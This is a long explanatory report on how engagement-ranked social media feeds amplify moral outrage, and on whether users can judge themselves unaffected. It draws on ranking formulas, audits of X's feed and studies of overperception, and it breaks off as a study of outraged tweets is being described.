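# Outrage in social media feeds, and whether people can judge themselves unaffected by it

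## What is outrage amplification, and what does it mean to think oneself exempt?

Outrage amplification happens when a social media feed shows people more moral outrage than another way of ordering posts would. Moral outrage is anger, often mixed with disgust, at a perceived moral wrong, usually with a wish to blame or punish someone. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube use machine learning to choose what each user sees, largely by predicting which posts that user will react to, and outrage draws reactions. Researchers have asked how much this increases the outrage in people's feeds, and whether it changes their politics or how they see other groups. Many users believe that feeds amplify outrage and that this affects other people but not themselves.

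Suppose Dana votes for one of the two main American parties. She opens an app over lunch and sees, near the top, a post in which a supporter of the other party uses a county's voting record to mock residents who lost their homes in a flood. She is furious. She writes an angry reply, reads a few dozen others like it, and puts the phone away thinking that the post shows what the other party is like. That afternoon, a colleague mentions rage bait. Dana has heard of it and feels sorry for people who fall for it, but it doesn't occur to her that she may have done so at lunch.

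Her anger is moral outrage, since she thinks the author has done wrong and would like him to suffer for it. She replied instead of scrolling on, which is typical of anger. The psychologist Bethany Teachman explains in UVA Today's *Q&A* on rage bait (2025) that anger pushes people towards whatever set it off, while anxiety and sadness make them want to withdraw.

The person who wrote the post belongs to Dana's out-group, a group she is not part of, which in this field is usually the opposing political party. Dana has also formed perceived norms, which are beliefs about what other people commonly do or approve of, from this one post and its likes. Her descriptive norm is about what people do (how many supporters of that party jeer at flood victims), and her prescriptive norm is about what they approve of (how many of them would think the joke was fine).

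### Rage bait

*The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait* (Oxford University Press, 2025) defines rage bait as "online content deliberately designed to elicit anger or outrage", typically posted to bring traffic or engagement to a page or account. Oxford's lexicographers found that use of the term had tripled in twelve months, and traced it to a 2002 Usenet post about a driver's reaction when another driver flashes their lights to get past.

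People often make rage bait for money. In Stanford University's *Why we can't stop clicking on rage bait* (2025), Angèle Christin, a communication scholar who has interviewed content creators, says it is most common among creators who live mainly on payments from the platforms. These creators get a share of the advertising revenue from their videos, so they earn more when they get more views, and they earn as much from a viewer who hates the video as from any other. Christin says rage bait usually shows a person confidently saying or doing something wrong, offensive or gross, with no nuance. Generative AI has made such material quicker to produce.

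The definition depends on what the author intended, which a reader cannot see. Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Characterization*, asked two people to sort 200 Japanese posts from X into rage bait and everything else. The two agreed on 78.5% of them, compared with about half expected from random guessing on a balanced set. So Dana cannot be sure whether whoever wrote the flood joke was trying to get replies or simply meant it. A ranked feed can move the post up in either case.

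### How a ranked feed orders posts

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or spend time on them. The order matters because people do not read to the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it introduced ranking, users were missing 70% of the posts in theirs.

Every large platform ranks posts in much the same way. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, describes the steps. The system first gathers the available posts from accounts the user follows and removes those that break the rules. A lightweight model narrows these to about 700. Larger models then predict how long the user will look at each post and whether they will skip it or send it to a friend. The system combines these predictions into a single score for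 each of about 500 posts and sorts them from highest to lowest.

The score itself is simple arithmetic. For each possible reaction, the system multiplies the predicted probability by a weight, which is a number saying how much that reaction counts, and then adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Meta (2023) published a version of this formula for Explore, Instagram's page of recommended posts, with separate terms for clicks, likes and other reactions. Machine learning models estimate the probabilities, and people choose either the weights or the targets used to tune them.

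Here is an invented example with only two reactions. Post A is a photograph of a neighbour's puppy. Post B is the flood joke.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with replies weighted 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.54 |

With both weights at 1, the puppy post ranks first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, post B scores 0.04 + (10 × 0.05) = 0.54 and the flood joke ranks first instead, though neither the posts nor Dana has changed. The order flips once a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes, and a reply counts for about ten in X's published weights, as reported by Social Media Today. Real probabilities are mostly smaller than those in the table, but dividing them all by the same number would not change the order.

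The system doesn't have to detect anger to make this calculation. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), written by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that most systems in effect predict a user's reaction to a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. They look for patterns in behaviour and have very little human insight built into them. Narayanan gives the example of an advertisement showing earwax or toenail fungus. Very few people click on any advertisement, so if a small fraction click on the disgusting one out of morbid curiosity, the system records a success and nothing about the people who recoiled. Posts that provoke outrage can rise in a feed the same way. If people like Dana have replied to posts like the flood joke, the predicted chance of a reply goes up, whatever the replies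 said.

Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a sign that they want more. For example, in its list of signals for Instagram, Meta counts commenting, along with liking and resharing, as a "positive action" that helps predict how likely someone is to enjoy a post, and mentions no exception for angry comments.

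The puppy and the flood joke are made up, but the pattern in the table resembles what Qi and colleagues found on X. They had a language model label posts as rage bait or not, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran it over 17.4 million Japanese posts from October 2022 to June 2023, flagging 6.4%. Relative to the author's follower count, flagged posts gathered likes about as fast as other posts but gathered replies and quotes faster, an advantage that lasted for days. In a separate set of posts, they detected anger in 27% of replies to rage bait and 4% of replies to other posts. Rage bait would therefore gain little from a ranking formula that counts only likes, and a good deal from one that counts replies heavily. But these counts come from a live platform, so they reflect both what users did and which posts X's ranking had already shown them.

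A formula can also lower a post's score. Meta's version for Explore subtracts a term for the chance that the user will ask to see less of such content. Suppose that one user in a hundred would do so for the flood joke, and nobody would for the puppy. If that request has a weight of 20, the joke loses 0.20 but still leads, by 0.34 to 0.20. The puppy leads only if the weight is above 34.

How much outrage such a system promotes thus depends partly on a few numerical weights, which companies change often. Narayanan notes in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that Twitter left the weights out of the ranking code it released in 2023 because it adjusted them too frequently. Facebook at one point counted a reshare as worth thirty likes. In 2020, after its staff had found that viral posts were more likely to be harmful, it cut that figure to 1.5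 but left the weight on comments high. In his longer essay for the institute, Narayanan thinks it quite possible that the high comment weight backfired too, since divisive posts reliably attract comments, but he adds that nobody outside the company can know without more of its internal documents.

### Four things a person may claim to be free of

Dana's remark about people who fall for rage bait is hard to check because "fall for" could mean several things. If it means being persuaded, she is right that she didn't, since she ended up disagreeing with the author more than ever. If it means giving a provocateur the reaction he wants, she did fall for it. She might be claiming to be free of at least four things: a skewed feed, a skewed picture of other groups, changed attitudes, and unwarranted outrage. Each needs different evidence, which this report covers below in that order.

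A feed amplifies a kind of post when it shows that kind more often than some other named feed would. Someone can check whether Dana's feed amplifies outrage without knowing anything about her psychology. They collect the posts that the ranked feed showed her and those that a comparison feed would have shown her, then count the outraged posts in each. If 30 posts in 100 are outraged in the ranked feed and 20 in 100 in the other, the ranking has amplified outrage by half. The comparison is usually with the chronological feed, but that is a convention, and Narayanan points out that newest-first is also an algorithm with its own biases. Being clever or sceptical does not get Dana a better feed, because the system records what she does with a post, not what she thinks of it.

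Checking Dana's picture of the other party requires comparing what she believes about its supporters with what they report about themselves. If she guesses that half of them would find the flood joke acceptable, and a good survey finds that one in ten would, she is off by forty percentage points, however sure she feels. This is an example of overperception, which means judging others to be more outraged or hostile than they report being. It can begin with misreading the author of a single post, and *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) links misreadings of individuals to mistaken beliefs about whole groups. William Brady, the psychologist who led that work, suggests in Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other* that when algorithms favour extreme political views, people come to think the two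 sides are further apart than they are. A skewed feed may not have this effect, since a reader might allow for the skew. Nor does a mistaken picture prove that a feed caused it, because Dana also talks to her friends and watches television.

Changes in attitude are harder to establish. The most common measure is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. If Dana gives her own party 80 out of 100 for warmth and the other party 25, her gap is 55 points. To tell whether her feed affected that gap, we would need to know what it would have been had she spent the same months with a different feed, which nobody can observe. Researchers instead assign different feeds to large groups of people at random and compare the averages, which measures the effect on the groups but not on Dana in particular. Attitudes can also change separately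 from beliefs. Dana might learn that nine in ten supporters of the other party would be ashamed of the joke, and still like them no better.

The claim to be free of unwarranted outrage is different because it is partly moral. Outrage is warranted if the thing really happened, if it was wrong, if the anger is proportionate, and if it is directed at the people responsible. Counting posts can't settle all of these questions. A heavily skewed feed may consist entirely of true reports of real injustices, and a chronological feed may include lies. Teachman describes anger as a signal that something unfair has happened, but such a signal can be mistaken. Dana's outrage seems only partly warranted. If the post is real and means what it appears to mean, she has good reason to be angry with its author. She has much less reason to be angry with the tens of millions of people who vote as he does.

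Three further terms describe how Dana thinks about herself and others. Third-person perception is the belief that media influence other people more than oneself, an idea dating to W. Phillips Davison's *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). The bias blind spot, named after *The bias blind spot* (2002) by Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, is the tendency to see biases more readily in others than in oneself. Self-exemption is accepting that feeds distort people's judgement in general but believing that they don't distort one's own.

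A person who thinks herself exempt may be correct. Feeds could well affect some people less than others, and Dana could be one of those less affected, perhaps in her attitudes but not in her picture of the other party. To find out, she would need to say which of the four she means and then look for evidence about it.

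## Do ranked feeds show people more outrage and teach them to express it?

The amount of outrage in a ranked feed is weak evidence by itself of what the ranking does, because people choose whom to follow. If Dana follows forty angry columnists, she will see a lot of outrage in any order. To isolate the effect of ranking, a researcher needs to compare a ranked and an unranked feed for the same person at the same moment.

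### Twitter's ranked feed against a chronological one

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 Americans who used the platform at least a few times a week. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed and covered the page so that they could not read ahead. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed.

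Participants then read all of these tweets, about twenty each, in random order. For each tweet, they said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If they thought a tweet was political, they also said whether its author expressed hostility towards an out-group and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Because everyone rated tweets from both of their own feeds, differences between people cannot explain the differences between feeds.

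The table gives the main results in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed. If ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations would put the average ranked tweet above about 69% of the chronological ones.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
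| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's own anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility towards an out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The same differences look more modest as percentages. Among political tweets, 62% expressed anger in the ranked feed and 52% in the chronological one. Hostility towards an out-group appeared in 46% and 38%. Ranking raised both shares by about a fifth. In political tweets, anger and hostility probably overlap a good deal with moral outrage, though they are not quite the same.

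The ranking showed people more tweets from the other side. The out-group's share of political tweets rose from 11% to 16%, while the in-group's share barely changed, from 48% to 50%. A reader like Dana would therefore have seen more tweets from the other party in the ranked feed, and the feed would also have been angrier.

Twitter's ranking cannot just have been giving people the political tweets they would have chosen on reflection. In Twitter's own tests, users spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, which economists would call a revealed preference, meaning a wish inferred from what people do. Milli and colleagues asked for stated preferences as well. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they were less keen on the political tweets that the ranking had picked than on those in the chronological feed.

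The researchers then re-sorted each participant's twenty or so tweets to put the ones they said they wanted first, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed. But hostility fell almost entirely because tweets attacking the participant's own side dropped out, while tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before. People seem to want less outrage directed at them, and to mind their own side's outrage much less. However, the pool was small and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of it, so it may have given participants few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

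Participants rated every tweet, which people don't do when they normally read a feed, and they were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users generally. They may also have seen anger in tweets when whoever wrote them felt none. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, label the same tweets from their text, and the results were similar. In a separate audit of Twitter in 2023, Paul Bouchaud and colleagues also found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The evidence that Twitter's ranking amplified anger in early 2023 is therefore fairly good. The drop in feelings about the out-group is a reaction to single tweets, measured seconds after reading them. Longer experiments, such as the one by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) on X, are needed to tell whether attitudes change too.

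### Liking what one values and replying to what one doesn't

Whether a person wants to see a tweet may reflect a passing mood. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with the values people say matter to them, which are more settled. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's ranked For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed. Participants also filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, including tradition, caring and the preservation of nature.

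The researchers trained a language model on human judgements and used it to score each post for the values it expressed. They used these scores to work out which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the For You feed. The ranking favoured posts that expressed obedience to rules, the security of society, and tradition. It demoted posts about caring, being dependable, and concern for all people.

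They used a rank correlation to measure how well this suited each user. It would be +1 if the ranking favoured values in the same order as the user prioritised them, −1 if the order was reversed, and 0 if the two orders were unrelated. The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, at 0.30, but the values that the ranking favoured correlated slightly negatively with users' own, at −0.15.

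| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the ranking favoured, in the replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The researchers preregistered the replication, meaning they fixed the analysis before seeing the data. The replication confirmed the gap between the parties, but not that the ranking runs against Republicans' values, since the correlation for Republicans was just above zero. All of the figures for the ranking are small. A correlation of −0.15 means the feed fits its users' values slightly worse than a feed that ignored those values.

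Participants also estimated which values the ranking was promoting, and they overestimated how well their feeds matched their own values. The correlation between their own values and those they thought the ranking promoted was 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats.

Replies may explain how the ranking went wrong. People liked and reposted what matched their values, but they replied to a more mixed set of posts, which for Democrats leaned slightly toward posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up 6.8% of these reactions, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, X's ranking has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that maximum weight, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total if every other reaction counted as one like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this could create a loop in which a user argues with an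 objectionable post, receives more posts like it, and argues with those as well.

They did not test the loop, and their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence for the study's other findings. Their record of individual behaviour contains 961 reactions with scored values, from 149 people over 24 hours. If 6.8% of those were replies, the argument about replies rests on about 65 of them, divided between two parties. The partisan gap also has a simpler possible explanation. American conservatives tend to care more about tradition and security than liberals do, so a ranking that favoured those values for everybody would suit Republicans better, whether or not Democrats argued with anyone. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that X might carry more right-wing content, and that the study was observational.

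The researchers also did not measure outrage. A calm post praising tradition counts as a mismatch for someone who cares little about tradition, while a furious post can match its reader's values. The data therefore don't fully support the headline about rage bait. Nor do they fully support Stanford HAI's article on the study, which reports that people engage more with content they disagree with, because the table shows the opposite for likes and reposts. The study adds to Milli's audit a plausible reason, based on one kind of reaction, why a ranked feed might drift away from what people say they want.

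### What X has changed since

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported that explanation in an August 2026 post responding to the study. In the post, quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that the biggest cause of rage bait in people's feeds had been "the reply predictor", and that the company had known "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". In July, X had multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by friends. Bier said this had cut rage bait by an order of magnitude, which would mean to roughly a tenth of its previous level.

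Bier's admission of an embarrassing fault is more credible than his claim of improvement. As X's product chief, he could see internal data that outsiders can't, and he had little reason to invent the fault. The claimed improvement makes the company look good, and he gave no figures and did not say how X had counted rage bait.

A platform could fight angry replies by giving more weight to replies between friends, because friends' posts would then overtake strangers' rage bait. In the example of the puppy and the flood joke, a reply counted as much as ten likes, and the joke led by 0.54 to 0.20. Suppose now that Dana and the puppy's owner are friends on X, that the joke's author is a stranger, and that a reply to a friend counts as much as 150 likes. The puppy's score rises to 0.10 + (150 × 0.01) = 1.60, while the joke's stays at 0.54. But if a friend of Dana's had posted the joke, it would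 score 0.04 + (150 × 0.05) = 7.54, so the change would do nothing about a feud between friends.

A little outside evidence suggests that feeds became more familiar. *Twitter Thoughts For You*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted the first 300 items in one For You feed before and after the change, and found that the share from followed accounts rose from 27% to 37%. The count covered only one person's feed and didn't measure how many posts were angry. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X also began that July to favour replies from accounts the reader follows.

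X has since become easier to inspect. On August 13 it published working ranking code and the actual weights, including one that makes copying a post's link worth 40 likes, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. At the same time, it released a tool that shows people who post regularly how the ranking has treated their posts and account (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*). In October Elon Musk announced two further changes, which Tom's Guide presented as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies (*Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*).

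Some of the later changes target bait more directly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the published code from late 2026, Mick describes a label for posts that push people to reply. A labelled post is supposed to get no credit for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force because one switch is missing from the public code. The rule might also miss the flood joke, which doesn't include a request for replies. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" has also grown, and by Mick's reading it now cancels about 79 likes. That is more than twice what the puppy post needed to overtake the joke in the earlier example, but people writing a furious reply may not think to mark the post "not interested".

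Finding out how much outrage a feed contains requires counting the posts that express it, as Milli and colleagues did, because the ranking weights alone don't show this. Their figures come from 2023 and Epstein's from 2024, so neither set describes X's feed at the end of 2026.

### What people share without being told to

The best-known evidence that people favour outrage of their own accord is a study of 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) counted words that are only moral, such as "duty", only emotional, such as "fear", or both, such as "hate". Tweets had about 20% more retweets for each moral-emotional word they contained, so a tweet that would otherwise get 100 retweets would be expected to get 120 with one such word and 144 with two. The researchers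 called this moral contagion, and found it was stronger among people of similar politics than across the political divide.

Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn challenged the finding in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021). They compared the moral contagion model with a deliberately absurd one, in which tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. Across several collections of tweets, the moral contagion model did no better than the XYZ model. In a very large and messy dataset, almost anything that can be counted will correlate with sharing, often because both depend on something else, and the result can change with the analyst's choices about which other factors to adjust for.

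Brady and Jay Van Bavel, one of the original researchers, answered the same year in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They preregistered a new replication, so they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards, and pooled the results of the available studies. They found the association again, but it was smaller on average than the original 20%. This addresses the worry that the first result was a fluke of analysis, but it does not fully answer the objection from Burton, Cruz and Hahn, because the finding is still a correlation. Tweets with moral-emotional words may tend to be about bigger news, or come from accounts with more excitable followers. As Milli and colleagues point out, studies of this type do not account for whom users chose to follow.

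Mentioning the other side seems to affect sharing more than moral language does. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the political out-group, such as an opposing politician's name, raised the odds of a share by 67%. On average, the effect of these words was almost seven times as strong as that of moral-emotional words. They also predicted angry reactions on Facebook, while words about the in-group predicted "love" reactions.

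The paper's title slightly overstates what the word counts can show, because a post can name an opponent without attacking them, though the angry reactions suggest that many of these posts were hostile. The posts also came from professionals with an audience to keep. Still, the result fits Dana's lunch break well, since people on her side could share the flood joke as evidence about its author's party.

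Outrage also helps unreliable material spread. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), by Killian McLoughlin, William Brady and colleagues, analyzes just over a million links on Facebook and about 44,500 tweets, and reports two experiments with 1,475 people. Links to untrustworthy sources drew more outrage than links to trustworthy ones. Links that drew more outrage were also shared more, and this association was at least as strong for misinformation as for reliable news. On Facebook, people were also more likely to share outrage-provoking misinformation without opening the link. The researchers mostly judged the reliability of sources rather than individual stories, so some of the stories they counted as misinformation may have been true.

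A feed that ranks posts higher when they are predicted to get more shares could therefore promote an outrageous false story, even if nothing in the ranking favors falsehood itself. But the study examined what people did with links they had seen, and did not compare a ranked feed with an unranked one.

### Learning to express outrage

In this account so far, users' habits are fixed. But users may also learn to express more outrage in public, and there are two well-studied ways this could happen.

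In reinforcement learning, people repeat what has brought them rewards. A standard textbook version says that a person keeps an estimate of how much reward an action will bring, and corrects it after each attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

Suppose Dana expects an angry post to get 2 likes, and it gets 12. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate rises to 2 + 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 3. If the next angry post also gets 12, it rises to 3.9. If her calmer posts keep getting 2, angry posts will start to look like the better choice, even if she isn't aware of calculating anything.

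Norm learning doesn't require rewards. Dana sees how people in her part of the network talk and talks the same way. She is following a perceived norm, which she can pick up before she has posted anything.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues looked for both processes in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets that people had labelled for moral outrage, then used it to classify 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Some of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's bitterly partisan nomination to the US Supreme Court. The others had tweeted about United Airlines after staff had a passenger dragged off a plane, which angered people across the political spectrum.

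Users whose outraged tweets received more likes and shares than usual expressed more outrage afterwards, but the effect was small. Doubled feedback on outrage predicted about 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. For a user who writes 100 outraged tweets in a month, that would be two or three more. The researchers argue that small increases can add up over time and across a network, and that feedback to a politician or celebrity may far more than double.

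Timing helps show the direction of influence, because Tuesday's tweets cannot have caused Monday's likes. But it doesn't rule out a common cause. A scandal that worsens over several days could bring in likes on Monday and provoke more outrage on Tuesday without anyone learning from the likes.

The link between likes and later outrage was weaker for users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common. The two types of learning could explain this. People surrounded by outraged posts can see that outrage is normal there and will express it with or without encouragement, so they learn little from a few extra likes. In the formula, their estimate is already high and the correction is close to zero. Another possible explanation is that people who already express a lot of outrage have less room to increase it.

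In two experiments with 240 people in total, researchers set the norm for expressing outrage on a mock version of Twitter. Participants looked through posts from their new network, which were mostly outraged for some people and mostly neutral for others. They then chose repeatedly between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes and shares their choice received. Compared with participants in the neutral network, those in the outraged network chose outrage more readily and relied less on feedback to learn what others would like.

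Participants were randomly assigned to networks, so an ongoing scandal cannot explain these results. But choosing between ready-made tweets for an invented audience is easier than writing your own under your own name. Both parts of the study also measured expression rather than feeling. Dana could learn to post more angrily without feeling any angrier, much as people learn to swear in one office and not in another.

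The case that ranked feeds teach outrage combines findings from several studies, none of which involved switching a ranking algorithm on or off. Milli's audit found that a ranked feed showed more anger than a chronological one, and experiments by Brady and colleagues found that people match the outrage around them and respond to rewards for it. If ranking also shows outraged posts to more people, those posts can collect more likes, which would further encourage people to express outrage. Each step has some support, but testing the whole sequence would require giving people different rankings for months and tracking what they write.

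### Whether the ranking is needed at all

If users like, reward and copy outrage, the algorithm may add little. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg tested a version of this idea in *Can we fix social media?* (2025) on a simulated platform where every user was a language model.

Each simulated user had a profile drawn from an American election survey, with details such as age, political leaning and interests. The users read a short feed and could write a post about a news story, repost somebody else's or do nothing. After reposting, they could also follow the author. Although no model predicted what each user would react to, the simulated users still formed partisan clusters, a few accounts got most of the attention, and more partisan accounts gained more followers and reposts.

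A repost shows a post to new people, and some of them follow its author. Emotional and partisan posts get more reposts, so their authors gain followers, whose feeds then carry more such posts. Over time, these new follows cause part of the increase that people usually blame on the ranking.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, and none worked well. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but gave extreme posts a greater advantage. A bridging algorithm, which promotes posts that appeal to people on both sides, weakened the link between partisanship and attention but concentrated attention on fewer accounts.

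This is evidence that partisan attention can arise without personalised engagement ranking, but weaker evidence that real platforms work this way. A language model told to act as a conservative retiree may produce a caricature, and it has learned how people talk online from text that includes years of posts from ranked platforms. The simulation did not measure moral outrage. Popularity also affected its basic feed, since posts from accounts a user did not follow were more likely to appear if they already had many reposts.

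Milli's percentages, which come from real users, partly support Larooij and Törnberg. In people's chronological feeds, which had no ranking, 52% of the political tweets expressed anger. Ranking raised that to 62%, so most of the anger came from the accounts that people had chosen to follow. But neither those choices nor the structure of the network can explain the increase, because both feeds belonged to the same people at the same time.

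The chronological feed's 52% may itself reflect the effects of ranking. Milli and colleagues note that users often follow accounts that a ranked feed first showed them, and that people who tweet may have learned to write what the ranking rewards. Both effects would add anger to the chronological feed, so the ten-point gap would understate how much years of ranking had increased anger on Twitter, though a comparison of two feeds on one day cannot show by how much.

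## How do feeds change what people think other groups are like?

A feed that shows Dana extra anger misleads her about the other party only if she draws a false conclusion from it. Two such mistakes are common. She may assume the posts in her feed are typical of the party's supporters, when a few supporters write most of the hostile posts and the ranking pushes those posts up. She may also think the author of a particular post was angrier than he was.

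Statistics about who writes the posts could correct the impression left by a skewed sample, but they wouldn't help Dana judge a stranger's mood from two lines of text, so misread posts need a different remedy.

### When a few people write most of the hostile posts

In an invented example, 1,000 people use a social network. Thirty of them each write ten hostile posts a day, and the other 970 each write one ordinary post. That makes 300 hostile posts out of 1,270, so 3% of the people produce 24% of the posts. If a ranking algorithm shows each hostile post to twice as many readers as an ordinary one, hostile posts account for 600 of every 1,570 views, or 38%.

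| What Dana might count | Hostile share |
|---|---|
| People in the group | 3% |
| Posts in a chronological feed | 24% |
| Posts in the ranked feed | 38% |

If Dana assumes that everyone posts about equally often, she will conclude from the ranked feed that about 380 of the 1,000 are hostile, when only 30 are. Her estimate is too high by 35 percentage points. About 21 of those points come from differences in how much people post, and the ranking adds the rest, so switching to a chronological feed would remove less than half of her error.

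The calculation is easier to reverse in odds. Among the people, the odds are 30 hostile to 970 ordinary. Multiplying the 30 by 10 for the posting rate and by 2 for the ranking gives the odds in Dana's feed, 600 to 970. To recover the odds among the people, she would have to divide the 600 by 20, but the app doesn't show her the 10 or the 2.

Members who never post make the feed even less representative of the group. If the group has another 1,000 members who only read, the hostile share of its members falls to 1.5%, yet the feed looks the same. Real networks work much like this. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, writes that research has repeatedly found that a tiny minority of very active users produce the vast majority of political content while most users just watch. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory*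 (2026) reports that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content.

The funhouse mirror comparison comes from *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024), a review by the psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel. In the abstract, quoted in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*, they argue that norms on social media are often more extreme than those offline and so give people false ideas of what others think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Knowt's study notes on the review, *Funhouse Mirror Factory*, list some of its figures: 3% of active accounts are toxic but produce 33% of all content, 1% of communities start 74% of online conflicts, and 0.1% of users share 80% of fake news.

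The 33% covers everything those accounts wrote, including their remarks about gardening, so it doesn't mean that a third of what people read is toxic. In the invented group, by contrast, everything the hostile people write is hostile.

### Mistaking many posts for many people

*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people make Dana's mistake. Its three surveys, run between June 2023 and April 2024, covered 1,090 American adults in total, with quotas for age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants read about an earlier study that used Google software to score comments on Reddit, a large discussion site. That study counted a comment as toxic if the software predicted that nine people in ten would find it hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. Participants then guessed what share of active accounts had posted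 at least one toxic comment in 18 months.

Across the three surveys, people guessed on average that 41% of accounts were toxic, when the true figure was 3.1%. They were much better at judging how much those accounts posted. In the first survey, they guessed that toxic accounts had written 38% of everything on Reddit, and the true figure was 33%. But they also guessed that 38% of accounts were toxic, as though everyone posted at the same rate.

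In the same survey, participants guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, but the study they had read about found that 8.5% had. They thought more than a third had shared ten or more false articles, when fewer than one in 200 had.

A looser idea of "toxic" than the software's does not seem to explain why participants overestimated how many accounts post toxic comments. Lee and colleagues had 185 people sort twenty real comments, half of which the software had classed as severely toxic. The participants sorted the comments accurately, with no bias toward either category, but still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted toxic comments. All but eight guessed too high.

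However, the size of the error depends heavily on the threshold. The researchers counted the Reddit accounts again using looser definitions.

| Share of people who would find the comment severely toxic | Accounts with at least one such comment | How far the average guess exceeded this |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1% | 38 points |
| 80% | 13.9% | 28 points |
| 70% | 20.6% | 21 points |
| 60% | 29.4% | 12 points |
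| 50% | 33.1% | 8 points |

The question participants answered used the 90% threshold, so they were wrong by 38 points. But it would be roughly right to say that about 40% of people on Reddit have posted something that half of readers would consider nasty. The often-repeated 3% figure covers only the worst comments.

It is also unclear whether feeds cause the error. Participants who spent more time on Reddit, or on social media generally, were no more or less accurate. People overestimate the size of most small groups, possibly because people unsure of a percentage tend to guess nearer the middle of the scale, and a true value of 3% leaves far more room to guess too high than too low. The survey questions were also about users in general, not a political out-group, so the answers can't show how wrong Dana is about the other party.

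In the third survey, the researchers tried correcting the mistake. They randomly chose some of the 611 participants to make their guesses and then learn the real figures, while the others read about the history of Reddit. Those who learned the figures felt better than the others, saw less moral decline in their fellow Americans, and were more likely to realise that other people dislike harmful content as much as they do. But contrary to what the researchers expected, they were no less cynical and no more trusting of people in general.

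### Reading a post as angrier than its author

To test whether readers misjudge individual posts, Brady and colleagues, in their 2023 work on overperception, asked the people who wrote the posts how they had felt. The team used machine learning to find people who were tweeting about American politics, some with a lot of outrage and some with little. According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), the team contacted these people, and those who consented reported, within 15 minutes of posting, how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. The team then showed the tweets to 650 other people, who rated how outraged and how happy each author had been.

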